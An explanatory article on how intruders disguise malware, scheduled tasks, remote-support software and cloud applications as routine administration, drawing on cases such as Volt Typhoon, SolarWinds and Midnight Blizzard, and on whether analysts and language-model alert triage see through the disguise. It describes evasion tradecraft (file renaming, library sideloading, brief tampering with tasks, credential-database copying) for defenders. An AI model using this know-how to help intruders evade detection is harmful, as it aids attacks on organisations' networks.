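# Intrusions disguised as routine administration, and whether human and AI alert triage accepts the disguise

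## Security alerts and the administrative activity that attackers imitate

An intrusion disguised as routine administration leaves traces that look like the work of the staff who maintain the network. The intruder may name a malicious program after a system component, use the administrators' everyday tools, or act during normal maintenance hours. Each step then has an innocent explanation, and the reviewer has to decide whether to believe it.

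The reviewer usually works in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and handles security alerts. The reviewer first decides whether to close an alert as harmless or escalate it for investigation. This step is called alert triage, and language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have begun to do part of it. Analysts and models may be too quick to accept that activity is routine administration. They may also be reasoning correctly most of the time, because most activity that looks like administration is genuine.

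### From an event to a decision

In an invented example, a domain administrator's account creates a scheduled task on a Windows server at 02:10, during a patch window (the hours an organisation sets aside for installing updates). A domain administrator controls all the computers in a Windows network, and a scheduled task starts a program at a set time or in response to an event. The task's name resembles that of a software vendor's updater. When the task runs, it starts a tool that ships with Windows and carries Microsoft's digital signature.

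Before there is an alert, Windows can log events such as the creation of a task or the start of a program, depending on how the organisation has set up its logging. *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and nine partner agencies, reports that defenders often keep the default settings, which record too little detail to distinguish malicious activity from legitimate administration.

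Two kinds of software turn these traces into alerts. Endpoint detection and response software (EDR) runs on each computer it monitors. It records in detail which program started which, from what folder and with what instructions, compares this with patterns of attack behaviour, and can stop a program. A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects logs from across the network in one place and applies rules, filters and a baseline of business-as-usual activity to them, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025). A SIEM can therefore connect the administrator's sign-in on one server with the new task on another.

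A rule in either system might raise an alert whenever a scheduled task starts a Windows tool that intruders often misuse. The 02:10 task matches that rule, so the system creates an alert, which is a record containing the rule's name, a severity and the details of the events that triggered it.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs and found a similar routine for handling alerts across them. The analyst takes the alert, asks questions such as "Is the activity ongoing?", looks for answers in the SIEM, and weighs them against experience and knowledge of the organisation. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, point out that a closed alert may get no further review. If the alert was for a real attack, the attack then continues unseen, which is called a false negative. Escalating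 a harmless alert wastes scarce time. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026), a team at the security company CrowdStrike, put the review of a single detection at about an hour.

### Attacks, faulty alerts and benign triggers

An alert can indicate a real attack. It can also be faulty, meaning that the rule fired although the activity it is meant to detect did not occur. In a third case, the rule works as intended but the activity it matches is legitimate. An incident responder whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed called this a *benign trigger*, where "the condition is perfectly matched" but the purpose is a business one. For example, the same interviews describe rules that detect vulnerable versions of Java, which fire constantly and correctly in companies that have a lot of old Java.

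The line between benign triggers and faulty alerts is less clear in practice than in the definitions. One company sold a product called a "drop table", apparently a fold-down side table. "Drop table" is also a database command, so every sale set off the alarm for SQL injection, an attack that smuggles commands into a database. Alahmadi and colleagues discuss the case under benign triggers, but it would fit at least as well among the faulty alerts, because nobody had sent a database command.

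People often call both faulty alerts and benign triggers "false positives". Microsoft's Defender security product separates them by letting an analyst mark an accurate alert about normal behaviour as "Informational, expected activity". Microsoft's *Alert classification playbooks* call such an alert a "benign true positive" and give an authorised penetration test as the example. Microsoft explains that a SOC generally never wants to see a false positive again, whereas an expected-activity alert can still help to catch a real threat, because an attacker may one day do the same thing. Unlike a faulty rule, a rule that produces benign triggers needs no repair, and switching it off would also hide real intrusions.

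Few SOCs publish their data, so it is hard to establish how common benign triggers are. The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper is one lead analyst's figure for false positives, most of which they take to be benign triggers. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues counted them, using 115 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre from 2018 to 2022 and forensic reports on the attacks that had succeeded there. Only about 0.01% of the alerts were related to a successful attack. Of the alerts from 2020 onward, they classed 49% as benign triggers and 27% as failed attack attempts, and could not explain the remaining 24%. The 49% is a minimum because they counted only clear cases.

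It is also a poor guide to Windows administration, because the two largest groups of benign triggers were penetration tests (mock attacks the centre had commissioned) and logging failures, and the data included nothing from security software on individual computers.

### Why administrators set off so many alerts

An administrator's ordinary work overlaps heavily with an intruder's. Both install software on many machines, run commands on remote computers, create accounts, change permissions and schedule tasks, and both need high privileges. A rule that detects these actions will therefore flag both. Much of the legitimate activity is automated. CISA and its partners describe automated management jobs and vulnerability scanners whose privileged, suspicious-looking actions "drown analysts in log events" unless someone has separated them out beforehand.

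The SOC often doesn't know what the administrators are doing. If it did, it could dismiss most of these alerts in seconds. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a flood of unusual ICMP traffic, the messages that machines use to test connections and report errors. The networking team, which sat right next to the SOC, had no idea where it came from. The source was a new security tool that someone had deployed without telling anyone. At the supercomputing centre, the most persistent "attacker" that Yang and colleagues found, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up and not documented.

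Defenders sometimes respond to the noise by writing exceptions. CISA's red teams, which attack networks with the owners' permission, keep finding very broad exceptions for PsExec, a Microsoft tool for running commands on other computers. The exceptions exist because administrators use PsExec so regularly. But PsExec is a dual-use tool, a legitimate program that is equally useful to intruders, so the exceptions suppress alerts about intruders along with the benign ones.

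### Disguise by name and disguise by tool

The usual reference for intruders' methods is ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by the non-profit MITRE Corporation. It sorts methods into tactics (what the intruder wants to achieve) and techniques (how). Masquerading is a technique under the tactic Stealth, though older documents file it under Defense Evasion. Intruders masquerade by giving a malicious program, service, task, account or application the name or appearance of a legitimate one. MITRE's *Masquerading* (2017) defines the technique somewhat more broadly, as any manipulation of an object's name or location to evade defences.

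MITRE's *Masquerading* (2020), a sub-technique entry for tasks and services, closely fits the 02:10 case. Intruders can give a task the same name as a real one, or nearly the same, and add a reassuring description. The operators of the Maze ransomware, for instance, used a task called "Google Chrome Security Update". MITRE considers this hard to prevent because it relies on ordinary system features. For detection, it recommends looking for tasks with familiar names that run untrusted programs or system tools with a record of abuse.

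Living off the land means carrying out an intrusion with tools already present or trusted on the victim's systems. CISA's account focuses on tools built into the operating system but also covers remote-management software, which can by design run commands on every machine in the network. The intruder does not have to write custom tools and leaves few of the conventional traces that defenders search for, such as known malicious files. ATT&CK has no single entry for living off the land, which falls under many techniques, including those for scheduled tasks, command interpreters and the abuse of signed system programs. It can also overlap with masquerading, which in MITRE's classification includes renaming a system utility to escape monitoring.

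Signed tools also cause confusion, because people can mistake a signature for proof that a program is safe. To sign a program, the publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key, which nobody else should hold. Windows computes the fingerprint again and checks the signature against the publisher's certificate. If the check succeeds, someone with the key signed the file, and nobody has altered it since.

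The check does not show who started the program, with what instructions, or why. The signature on the tool that ran at 02:10 would be just as valid if an intruder had run it. The check also does not cover the name of the scheduled task, which is free text. CISA warns that administrators' tools have trusted attributes such as signatures, and that this "can mislead network defenders into thinking they are safe for all users".

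### What a language model receives and returns

A model that triages alerts receives each one as text. In the system Khanna and colleagues built for Windows detections, the text includes the command line, file name and folder of the program that triggered the detection, and the same details for its parent (the program that started it) and grandparent. It also includes the program's local and global prevalence, the ATT&CK tactic and technique, the severity, and sometimes analysts' notes from related detections, though any field can be missing.

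The model writes out its reasoning and then labels the detection malicious or benign. A second model reads the detection, the reasoning and the label, and estimates the probability that the label is correct. The team needed this second model because the reasoning usually ends by stating the answer. The first model then assigns that label a high probability whether or not it is correct, so the probability carries no useful information.

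One example is an alert for process injection, a method of hiding malicious code inside another program. A Windows service process had started PowerPoint. The model classified the alert as "benign". Its explanation was that Windows normally opens one application on behalf of another in this way, that the program was common, and that two threat scores in the record were very low. The second model gave a confidence of 0.99, high enough for the system to close the alert without human review. The classification matched the dataset's label, but attackers living off the land also produce familiar chains of programs and use common files.

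Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, gives the model more context: up to 25 of the events behind the alert, and information from tables that link people, devices and services. The model returns a verdict, a confidence and the identifiers of the events it relied on, so that an analyst can check them. A verdict of benign with a confidence of 0.7 or more closes the alert. Canale also instructs the model to treat every field as untrusted data. In the 02:10 case, this would include the task's name and description, since whoever created the task wrote them.

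A model can also search for evidence itself. Tsegai and colleagues give a model one alert and access to a SIEM, where it can look up other alerts on the same machine, trace a username or network address through the records, and count how often something happens. The model chooses what to look for and when to stop, then escalates or dismisses the alert with a written justification. Most of the alerts in their test concern web servers, mail and network traffic, not Windows administration, but the procedure would apply there too. For example, the model could check whether the 02:10 task also appeared on forty other servers that night, as it might in a real rollout, which a model limited to the alert's own fields could not do.

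### Two readings of the 02:10 task

Each of the task's four features has an innocent reading and a hostile one.

| Feature | Innocent reading | Hostile reading |
|---|---|---|
| Name like a vendor's updater | The vendor's installer, or an administrator rolling out the update, created the task | The intruder chose a name that a reviewer would pass over |
| Signed Windows tool | Installers and administrators use built-in tools for such jobs | The intruder chose a trusted tool to avoid bringing in malware |
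| 02:10, in the patch window | Updates happen at this hour because few people are working | The intruder expects staff to put odd events down to maintenance |
| Domain administrator's account | The administrator on duty, or that person's script, did the work | The intruder has stolen the administrator's password or session |

The innocent column describes what happens on most nights in most organisations, and an analyst who closes this alert may well be right. How often the analyst is right depends on the base rate, which is the share of such alerts that are real attacks.

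Some features are easier to imitate than others. An intruder can choose any name, use a tool already on the machine, and wait for the right hour. Using an administrator's account is harder because the intruder must first steal access to it. Once they have it, the log entry shows the real administrator's account, so a reviewer cannot detect the intrusion from the account name alone.

The best clue inside the alert is probably whether the task's name fits the tool it starts. An updater normally starts the vendor's own program from the vendor's folder, so a task with an updater's name that starts a general-purpose Windows tool is slightly odd, though real installers sometimes use built-in tools too. Better evidence lies outside the alert, in whether the vendor released an update that week and whether a named person had permission to install it on that server at that hour.

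## Incident reports: programs, services and scheduled tasks disguised as parts of Windows

Investigators have found real tasks much like the one at 02:10. Kaspersky's *Anatomy of a Cyber World* (2026), which covers the security company's 2025 casework, includes three named "EdgeUpdateWinr", "WindowsAutoTask" and "DefenderUpdatefor". The first two kept an intruder's remote access open, and the third started a program that destroyed files.

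A program's name alone gives a reviewer little evidence. Security software usually also records the program's folder, signer, parent program and prevalence (how many computers have the same file). Many products also record the original file name, which the publisher writes into the file when building it and which remains if someone renames the file. Disguises differ mainly in how many of these fields still look normal.

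### A system file's name in the wrong folder

Windows does not allow two files with the same name in one folder. An intruder who wants to give malware the exact name of a system program must therefore overwrite the original or put the malware in another folder.

CISA's *People's Republic of China State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Living off the Land*, a joint advisory from May 2023, lists names the Chinese group Volt Typhoon gave to programs that relayed its traffic. One, WmiPrvSE.exe, is the name of a genuine Windows component. Another, WmiPreSV.exe, is that name with a few letters changed. A third, cisco_up.exe, sounds like an updater from the networking company Cisco.

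An intruder's relay program named WmiPrvSE.exe would look normal in a list that shows only the names of running programs, because the real WmiPrvSE.exe runs on nearly every Windows computer. The real one sits in a subfolder of System32, the main Windows system folder. It has Microsoft's signature, and a Windows service process starts it. The intruder's program would normally lack the signature and be rare on other machines, and it would usually be in the wrong folder.

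Sometimes the file is genuine, with the right name and publisher, and only its location is odd. Volt Typhoon placed an outdated copy of a Microsoft library, comsvcs.dll, outside System32 on one victim's domain controller (the server that manages a Windows network's accounts) and used it to extract credentials from memory. Defenders can search temporary and public folders for files that belong in System32, but some legitimate programs bring their own copies of libraries, so each match still needs to be investigated.

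### A legitimate tool under another name

Intruders also rename tools that would attract attention under their own names. Volt Typhoon compressed stolen credential files with ronf.exe, probably a renamed copy of the archiving tool RAR, according to CISA's February 2024 advisory on the group's intrusions into American infrastructure.

A reviewer cannot tell from the new name that the program is RAR, and a rule that searches for RAR by name will not match it. Renaming does not change the file's contents, so the original name stored inside is unchanged and any signature remains valid. An intruder could edit that stored name in a signed file, but this would break the signature. A rule that compares the current and original names can therefore catch a simple renaming if the log contains both. The standard Windows record of a program starting has only the current name and path, but most EDR products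 add the original name.

The 2023 advisory also lists a program called cmdbak.exe in System32, apparently a copy of the Windows command interpreter, cmd.exe. If so, it was in the same folder as the original, and a system that measures prevalence by a file's contents would have counted it as one of the most common programs in the world. The main clue would then have been the mismatch between the names cmdbak.exe and cmd.exe.

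### Services and tasks with a vendor's name

An intruder can give a service or task a name that resembles a vendor's without touching any of the vendor's files. The scheduled task "EdgeUpdateWinr" ran every hour under SYSTEM, a powerful built-in account, as one would expect of a genuine updater. But it started an SSH server, a program for remote access, from a folder unrelated to Microsoft's Edge browser.

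The scheduled task "WindowsAutoTask" was harder to recognize as malicious because it started OpenVPN, a legitimate program for private network connections, from the program's normal installation folder. A reviewer could only have noticed that a task with a Windows-sounding name was starting another company's product, with a configuration file from an unrelated folder.

In another of Kaspersky's cases, the intruder registered a driver as a service whose name began with "MpKsl", a prefix that Microsoft Defender uses for one of its own drivers. The intruder started the service, stopped it, and deleted it along with the driver file. The intruder also ran a program called klnagentx.exe from a temporary folder. The name resembles that of Kaspersky's management agent, klnagent.exe.

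Some file names suit a particular machine. Volt Typhoon put a tunnelling program called SMSvcService.exe on a server that ran a company's telephone contact centre. Such a program opens a connection from inside the network to the intruder's server. On another of the victim's servers, a similar program was called BrightmetricAgent.exe, which resembles the name of Brightmetrics, a company that sells reporting software for business phone systems. To judge such a name, a reviewer has to know what the organisation runs on that server.

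Kaspersky's experience suggests that analysts can recognise many of these disguises once a rule flags the mismatch. Its analysts group alerts by the intruder's apparent aim, and the defence-evasion group includes tasks disguised as Windows components. That group had the lowest proportion of false positives, because legitimate activity rarely looks like this. For alerts about movement between computers, the ordinary work of IT staff was the main difficulty. The evasion group also includes deleted logs and tampered drivers, so the finding is not specific to tasks, but it suggests that a false name is stronger evidence of an attack than the use of an administrator's tool.

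### Signed Windows programs that run other code

Some Windows programs are designed to run other code. For example, rundll32 loads a library and runs a function from it, and mshta runs small applications written like web pages. Intruders can use these programs to run malicious code. The log then shows a genuine Microsoft program whose name, folder, signature and prevalence are normal.

The usual reference is LOLBAS, a public catalogue of programs, scripts and libraries that intruders misuse in these ways. *SENTINEL* (Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study of methods for detecting them, reports that the catalogue lists more than 347 Windows programs. Many of the entries are everyday administrative tools, so a program's presence in the catalogue is weak evidence that a particular use is malicious. A reviewer has to look at what started the program, what it loaded, and from where. For example,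 a reviewer has reason to be suspicious if a word processor started mshta, but usually not if an installer started rundll32.

Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues, in *Survivalism* (2021), tested ten popular antivirus products by using each of six built-in Windows tools to start a program that gave an outsider remote control of the computer. The products stopped 4 of the 60 attempts. Nine months after the team told the vendors, the products stopped 25. When the team changed the remote-control program but used the Windows tools in the same way, 19 of those 25 attacks worked again, so most of the new rules had apparently recognised the particular program rather than the misuse of the tool. Some vendors said that broader rules would raise too many false alarms. The products have changed since then, but administrators still use the same tools.

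Many programs look for their libraries first in their own folder, so an intruder can also copy a trusted program to a new folder and put a malicious library with the expected name beside it. For example, the "DefenderUpdatefor" task started a genuine Defender program from a public user folder, and the program then loaded the destructive library. In the same attack, the intruder misused the e-book manager Calibre in a similar way, and one copy turned up in a Windows Defender folder. The main program's signature was valid in both cases, so a reviewer would have had to check its folder and the signature of the library it loaded.

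Intruders can also run code inside a system program that is already in memory. Kaspersky found intruders running remote-control tools inside WerFault.exe, the Windows program that reports crashes. The file was genuine, so all the fields that describe it were correct. Its behaviour was the sign of trouble, since a crash reporter has no need to open remote sessions on other computers.

### Commercial remote-support software

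Help desks use remote monitoring and management (RMM) software, such as AnyDesk and ConnectWise's ScreenConnect, to look after many computers remotely. Intruders who install such a product can control a computer reliably without writing any malware. Blackpoint Cyber's *Defending What Attackers Already Trust* (2026) describes intruders who used these products exactly as designed, without exploiting any flaws in them.

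The file is the vendor's own, so its name, original name, signature and worldwide prevalence are all normal. Local prevalence may be more useful. If the help desk uses ScreenConnect on every computer, one copy of AnyDesk in the accounts department is worth checking. The program that started the installer can also be a clue. Red Canary's *2026 Threat Detection Report* (2026) describes RMM tools arriving through phishing pages and "paste-and-run" lures, which persuade users to paste and run a command. In those cases a browser or command window may start the installer, whereas a company would normally use its software-deployment system.

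If the intruder picks the same product as the help desk, most of these differences disappear. The reviewer then has to find out which vendor account or server the software connects to, and whether that account or server belongs to the organisation. Even this check may not expose an intruder who has broken into an outside IT contractor. Among the cases where Kaspersky's incident responders determined how an attack began, the intruder had come in through a supplier or another trusted partner in 15.5%.

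### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon used several of these disguises but relied mostly on tools already on the systems it entered. The 2024 advisory draws on investigations at several organisations in communications, energy, transport and water. The US agencies assess that the group works for the Chinese state and was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a future crisis.

The group usually got in through a flaw in an internet-facing device such as a firewall. It obtained an administrator's password and signed in through the victim's own virtual private network (VPN), the service that staff use to connect from outside. It then used Remote Desktop, a standard Windows feature for working on another computer, to reach the domain controller, which holds a database of password data for every account in the network. Windows locks that database while it is in use, so the group made a snapshot of the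 disk with one built-in tool and copied the database out of the snapshot with another, ntdsutil. Administrators use ntdsutil in a similar way to prepare the files for a new domain controller. In one case the group put the copy in a folder with a name like that of McAfee's antivirus logs.

CISA lists 20 built-in tools and commands that the group used to explore networks. They include PowerShell for scripting, WMIC for querying and controlling Windows computers, and simple utilities that list users or test connections. The group also tried to use Advanced IP Scanner, a network scanner that one victim's administrators had.

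After stealing the passwords, the group did little except return to check that its access still worked and to collect newer passwords. It probably copied the database from three domain controllers at one victim over four years. In some networks the agencies found signs of access going back at least five years.

Shoeb and colleagues give a figure of over 18 months and write that the group used only signed Windows utilities. Both statements oversimplify the case. CISA also found the disguised tunnelling programs, a free tool for copying a computer's memory, and Mimikatz, a well-known password stealer. A defender could have searched for these tools without having to judge anyone's routine work.

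The agencies give several reasons why the group went unnoticed for so long:

- Many organisations had no baseline of normal activity to compare it with.
- The group left few of the files and addresses that defenders usually search for.
- It used valid accounts, in some cases perhaps only during working hours.
- It deleted selected logs.
- Default settings had kept some of its commands out of the logs in the first place.
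- Its traffic came through hacked home and small-office routers, often in the victim's own area.

Most of these reasons explain why no alert appeared, and none involves an analyst who saw an alert and accepted an innocent explanation. The case is therefore weak evidence that analysts are too trusting, although it is often cited as the classic example of blending in.

The group did leave traces. When someone copies the password database, the Windows database engine can log that a new database was created in an unusual folder, and these entries often outlast the security log. Clearing the security log also creates an event. Administrators rarely clear it, so CISA recommends investigating every such event. CISA warned in 2023 that many other signs are commands also used in legitimate administration, and that defenders should not assume a match is malicious.

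### The SolarWinds compromise

In 2020, intruders reached their victims through genuine software updates. They hid a backdoor, a concealed means of remote control, in a component of Orion, SolarWinds' network-monitoring software. SolarWinds signed the altered component and published it in updates from March to May, and customers' administrators installed it as they would any other update. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) made the campaign public that December. The company later attributed it to APT29, a Russian state group.

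The backdoor passed every check in the preceding sections. The component's name, folder, signature and parent program were correct, and its prevalence was also reassuring because other customers who installed the update had the same file. Netresec's *Twenty-three SUNBURST Targets Identified* adds that the attackers never went further against most of the organisations that installed the update. Most victims therefore had no later intrusion to notice.

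The backdoor waited about two weeks before acting, which separated its activity from the installation of the update. It also checked for security and analysis tools, and did not proceed if it found certain ones. Then it contacted a domain whose name, according to DomainTools, superficially resembled that of a cloud-hosting service.

The backdoor's traffic imitated the Orion Improvement Program, a legitimate SolarWinds protocol. Outgoing messages had event labels such as "Orion". The replies looked like harmless data about software components, with the commands spread across long identification codes. The backdoor stored its own data in the Orion component's real configuration file. An analyst who knew Orion well would have expected an Orion server to send such messages, and might have been more easily reassured than one who did not know the product.

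Once inside, the intruders preferred stolen passwords and ordinary remote access, and they removed backdoors they no longer needed. They gave their own computers the names of real machines in the victim's network and connected mainly from IP addresses in the victim's country. A sign-in record could therefore show a familiar computer name and a plausible location.

They also changed legitimate scheduled tasks to start their own program, let it run, and then restored the original settings. They did the same with system utilities, briefly replacing the file and then putting the original back. Comparing a task's name with the program it starts, which gave the best clue in the 02:10 example, would have worked only during the short time that the task was changed.

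FireEye nevertheless found several signs that defenders could look for. The intruders' borrowed computer names appeared in certificates that anyone scanning the internet could collect, so an organisation could search for its own computer names at addresses it did not own. The same account might sign in from two places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them. Inside the network, one computer might sign in to several others under several accounts, which is uncommon in normal business. File records could show that a utility had been deleted, replaced, run and restored within a short time, and a history of task settings could show the temporary change.

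All of these checks compare records from different times or different machines. A person or model that receives one alert with a program's name, folder and signature would have to find other records to do any of them.

### How often intruders use these methods

The largest early measurement covers malware files, not whole intrusions. Barr-Smith and colleagues collected about 31.8 million samples and obtained records of how some 16 million behaved when run. On average, 9.41% of ordinary malware used at least one built-in or other legitimate tool in this way, compared with 26.26% of samples linked to advanced groups, many of them state-sponsored.

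The study also includes a comparison with harmless software, which later industry reports mostly lack. Only 2.05% of the harmless samples used such tools, so the behaviour was about four and a half times as common in ordinary malware. That ratio probably overstates how strongly the use of these tools indicates malicious activity on a real network, because the harmless samples were programs, not administrators at work. Both groups used the tools most often to run other code through a trusted program.

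More recent figures come from security companies' own cases. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 selected cases from November 2024 to October 2025, mostly from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Huntress reports on incidents across more than 230,000 organisations it protects, and gives a later figure in *RMM Abuse Is Up 277%*.

| Who collected it | Sample | What intruders used |
|---|---|---|
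| Sophos | 661 response cases, 2024–25 | Remote Desktop inside the network in 66% |
| Kaspersky, monitoring service | High-severity incidents among its customers, 2025 | PowerShell in 14.4%, rundll32 in 5.9% |
| Kaspersky, incident response | Its investigations in 2025 | AnyDesk in 7.5%, PsExec in 7.5% |
| Huntress | All incidents it observed, 2025 | RMM software in 24% |
| Blackpoint Cyber | Incidents its SOC triaged, 2026 report | RMM software in about 30% |
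| Huntress | Incidents its response team investigated, undated | RMM software in almost 40% |

These percentages are hard to compare because they measure different things. Kaspersky's 7.5% is for a single remote-support product, while Huntress and Blackpoint Cyber count the whole category. One of the two Huntress figures covers every incident, and the other covers only those that reached a specialist team.

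Huntress reports that abuse of remote monitoring and management (RMM) software rose by 277% in a year. ScreenConnect was the most common RMM product in its cases, according to Channel Dive. Sophos saw much less change. The number of Microsoft programs it found in attacks rose by 19%, but the most common ones were nearly the same as the year before, and AnyDesk was still the most abused remote-access tool. The increase Huntress reports may be real, but it may also partly reflect changes in its customers and detection rules.

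Kaspersky's figures also include authorised exercises, which made up 23.5% of its high-severity incidents because customers often ask the company to report them like attacks. Testers therefore probably account for some of the PowerShell use in the table.

The company figures also leave out how often administrators use the same tools for legitimate work. PowerShell's 14.4% is its share of serious incidents, but the probability that a given PowerShell alert is an attack could be far lower.

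### Undiscovered intrusions and unrecorded decisions

Incident reports cover only intrusions that someone discovered. In Kaspersky's response cases, about half the attacks lasted less than a day, and a third lasted a month or more. Attacks in the longer group typically lasted 108 days. Sophos found a median of three days between the start of an attack and its detection. Many of these attackers encrypted files or stole data for money, so the victim was likely to find out eventually. A quiet group like Volt Typhoon can stay out of such samples for years, so the best disguises are probably underrepresented.

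By the time an intrusion is discovered, the early evidence may be gone. Missing logs were the second most common problem in Sophos' general findings. Some firewalls kept logs for only seven days by default, and a few for only 24 hours. Investigators often cannot tell how the intruder obtained a password, let alone whether an alert appeared at the time.

Published reports also seldom record what analysts thought. When a company "missed" an intrusion, there may have been no rule to detect it, or an alert that nobody opened, or an analyst who read the alert and decided it was routine. Only the analyst's decision would show whether people believe these disguises too easily. Kaspersky reports that in its own monitoring service, automated analysis closed about 95,000 of roughly 400,000 alerts in 2025, and human analysts dismissed about 87% of the alerts they handled. It does not report how many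 of the closed alerts later proved to be real attacks.

Blackpoint Cyber reports that defenders stopped many intrusions early because they noticed a suspicious sequence of programs involving trusted tools. This is some evidence that analysts can see through a disguise, but their success rate is unknown without a count of the similar sequences they let pass.

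## Incident reports: applications, service identities and mailbox rules disguised in cloud systems

On a Windows computer, a reviewer can usually check a program's folder, signature and parent, even if an intruder has given it a false name. But many organisations now keep their mail, documents and customer records in cloud services such as Microsoft 365 and Salesforce. An intruder can steal data from these services without running anything on the victim's computers, so the reviewer may have no program to check.

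### Consent, tokens and service principals

Many cloud services use an open standard called OAuth to let other applications work with their data. Suppose an employee wants a scheduling tool to read their work calendar. The tool sends the employee to a Microsoft page that shows the tool's name, its publisher and the permissions it requests. If the employee consents, Microsoft issues the tool an access token, a string of characters that the tool presents with each request for data. The tool never receives the employee's password. Access tokens usually expire within an hour or two, but the tool may also receive a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens for weeks or longer. In most systems, anyone who steals a working token can use it.

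The scheduling tool acts for one employee and can reach only what that employee can. A backup service needs broader access, so an administrator can consent to it holding permissions of its own, which can let it read every mailbox in the organisation even when nobody is signed in. It proves its identity with its own credential, which may be a secret (in effect a password) or a certificate.

In Microsoft's identity system, Entra ID, each organisation has a separate environment called a tenant. A developer registers an application once, in their own tenant. Each customer's tenant then contains a service principal, the identity the application uses to sign in there. The developer's credential can therefore give access to the tenant of every customer who has consented to the application.

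The application's code runs on the developer's servers, where the customer's security software cannot monitor it. An intruder who misuses such an application, or who signs in with a stolen password, leaves traces mainly in the cloud service's logs. These logs record sign-ins, requests for data, and configuration changes, such as a new application or mailbox rule. Administrators and users make the same changes every day.

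### An application with a familiar name

An intruder can register an application, give it a reassuring name, and persuade someone to consent to it. Entra ID records the consent as an audit event named "Consent to application". The same event usually comes from an employee trying out a new tool or an administrator setting one up for everyone.

The name in that event is weak evidence, because the developer chose it. The reviewer can learn more from the publisher, including whether Microsoft has verified its identity, and from the consenting account and the permissions. A calendar tool, for example, has no obvious need to read mail. Microsoft (2024) also offers a rule that raises an alert when a user grants a previously unknown application "offline access", which lets it keep working when the user is not using it. Microsoft says such consents should generally be rare.

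In 2025, a criminal group used this disguise to steal data from many companies' Salesforce systems, which held customer records. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) describes the method. A caller posing as IT support told an employee to open the Salesforce page for connecting applications and enter a code. The code connected the company's data to the caller's copy of Data Loader, Salesforce's tool for importing and exporting large amounts of data. The intruders often used a modified version of the tool, and in some cases they named it "My Ticket Portal" to fit the IT support story.

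By June 2025 the group had breached at least 20 companies in the US and Europe, according to Fortune (2025). That month, the intruders took business names and contact details from one of Google's Salesforce systems before Google cut off their access.

The false name was meant to deceive the employee who approved the application. An analyst who later checked the log would have seen a real employee, probably at their usual computer, connecting what looked like a support tool. Google's account shows that the first person to judge a disguise may be an ordinary employee on the phone with a persuasive caller. It does not show that an analyst saw such a log entry and accepted it.

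ElAhdan, McWhirt and colleagues (2025) write in *Cybercrime Observations from the Frontlines* that Salesforce's Setup Audit Trail records a new connected application, and that its login records show the application's first access as a "Remote Access 2.0" login. They recommend an alert when an unfamiliar application gains access and the same user's account exports a lot of data within ten minutes. The group tended to start exporting right after the approval, whereas an administrator may connect a reporting tool and export nothing for days. But most of the records that such alerts depend on require a paid add-on, and Salesforce keeps the live event stream for only about three days.

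Their rule is also weak because it identifies approved applications by name, and an intruder can use the same name. It partly makes up for this by flagging approved applications that connect from outside the company's network or through an anonymising service. This would have caught much of the group's activity, since the group mainly used a commercial VPN and later the anonymity network Tor.

The group at first registered its applications from Salesforce trial accounts with webmail addresses, which a reviewer could have found suspicious. Later it used accounts it had stolen from unrelated organisations, so the creator field could show a real company.

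Some defenders stopped a theft partway. In one case the intruder exported data in small pieces, perhaps to avoid notice, and had taken only about 10% of the data when the victim detected the activity and revoked access.

Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (2026) shows that the same approach can work with AI agents that use Microsoft's new agent identities, which closely follow the older design for applications and share many of its weaknesses.

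### A new credential or permission on a trusted application

An intruder who already has some access may prefer to use an application that the organisation trusts. Adding a second secret or certificate lets the intruder sign in as that application, which keeps its genuine name, publisher and history. Entra ID records the change as an update to the application's certificates and secrets, or as new service principal credentials. Administrators regularly cause the same events when they replace expiring secrets and certificates.

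To tell an attacker's new credential from a routine replacement, a reviewer can check who added it and from where, whether the old one was about to expire, and whether anyone still uses the application. The reviewer can also check the application's later activity, because a routine replacement should leave its workload about the same. One of Microsoft's alerts flags an application that makes many more requests for mail within a few days of a credential change.

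Entra ID records a new permission as a separate event, an app role assignment. The usual cause is that an application has gained a feature. The permission to look for depends on the data at stake. For mail it is *full_access_as_app*, which gives the application access to the organisation's mailboxes. Microsoft advises checking each grant against what the application does.

That permission was central to the attack on Microsoft that the company detected on 12 January 2024. The intruders were APT29, the Russian state group behind the SolarWinds compromise, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. They proceeded in several steps:

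1. They guessed the password of an old account in a test tenant. The account did not require multi-factor authentication (MFA), a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone.
2. From there they took over an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment.
3. They created more OAuth applications of their own.
4. They created a new user account in the corporate environment and used it to consent to those applications.
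5. They used the old test application to grant the new ones *full_access_as_app*, and then read corporate mail.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Provides Defense Guidance After Nation-State Compromise* (2024) reports that the mail included that of some senior leaders.

An administrator might do any one of these things on a normal day. Together they are much harder to explain, because there was little reason for a new user to approve several new applications, and even less for a test application to grant access to corporate mailboxes. A reviewer could have seen this only by connecting records about a user, an old application and several new ones, probably from two tenants.

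Microsoft does not name the new applications, so it is unclear whether they imitated anything. It also does not say whether any of these changes raised an alert at the time. Its investigators found the attack through the applications' activity rather than their appearance, by reviewing requests to the mail system and using what they already knew about the group.

The group also guessed only a few passwords on a small number of accounts. It tried to make its location look ordinary by sending its traffic through home internet connections that real people also used. Microsoft says the IP addresses changed too quickly for defenders to search for them. Home connections are normal for people's accounts, but an application using one is probably a useful clue, because applications usually run in data centres.

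### A mailbox rule that hides replies

A mailbox rule automatically handles certain incoming messages, for example by moving newsletters to a separate folder. An intruder who takes over a mailbox can use a rule to keep the owner from seeing security warnings or replies to fraudulent messages.

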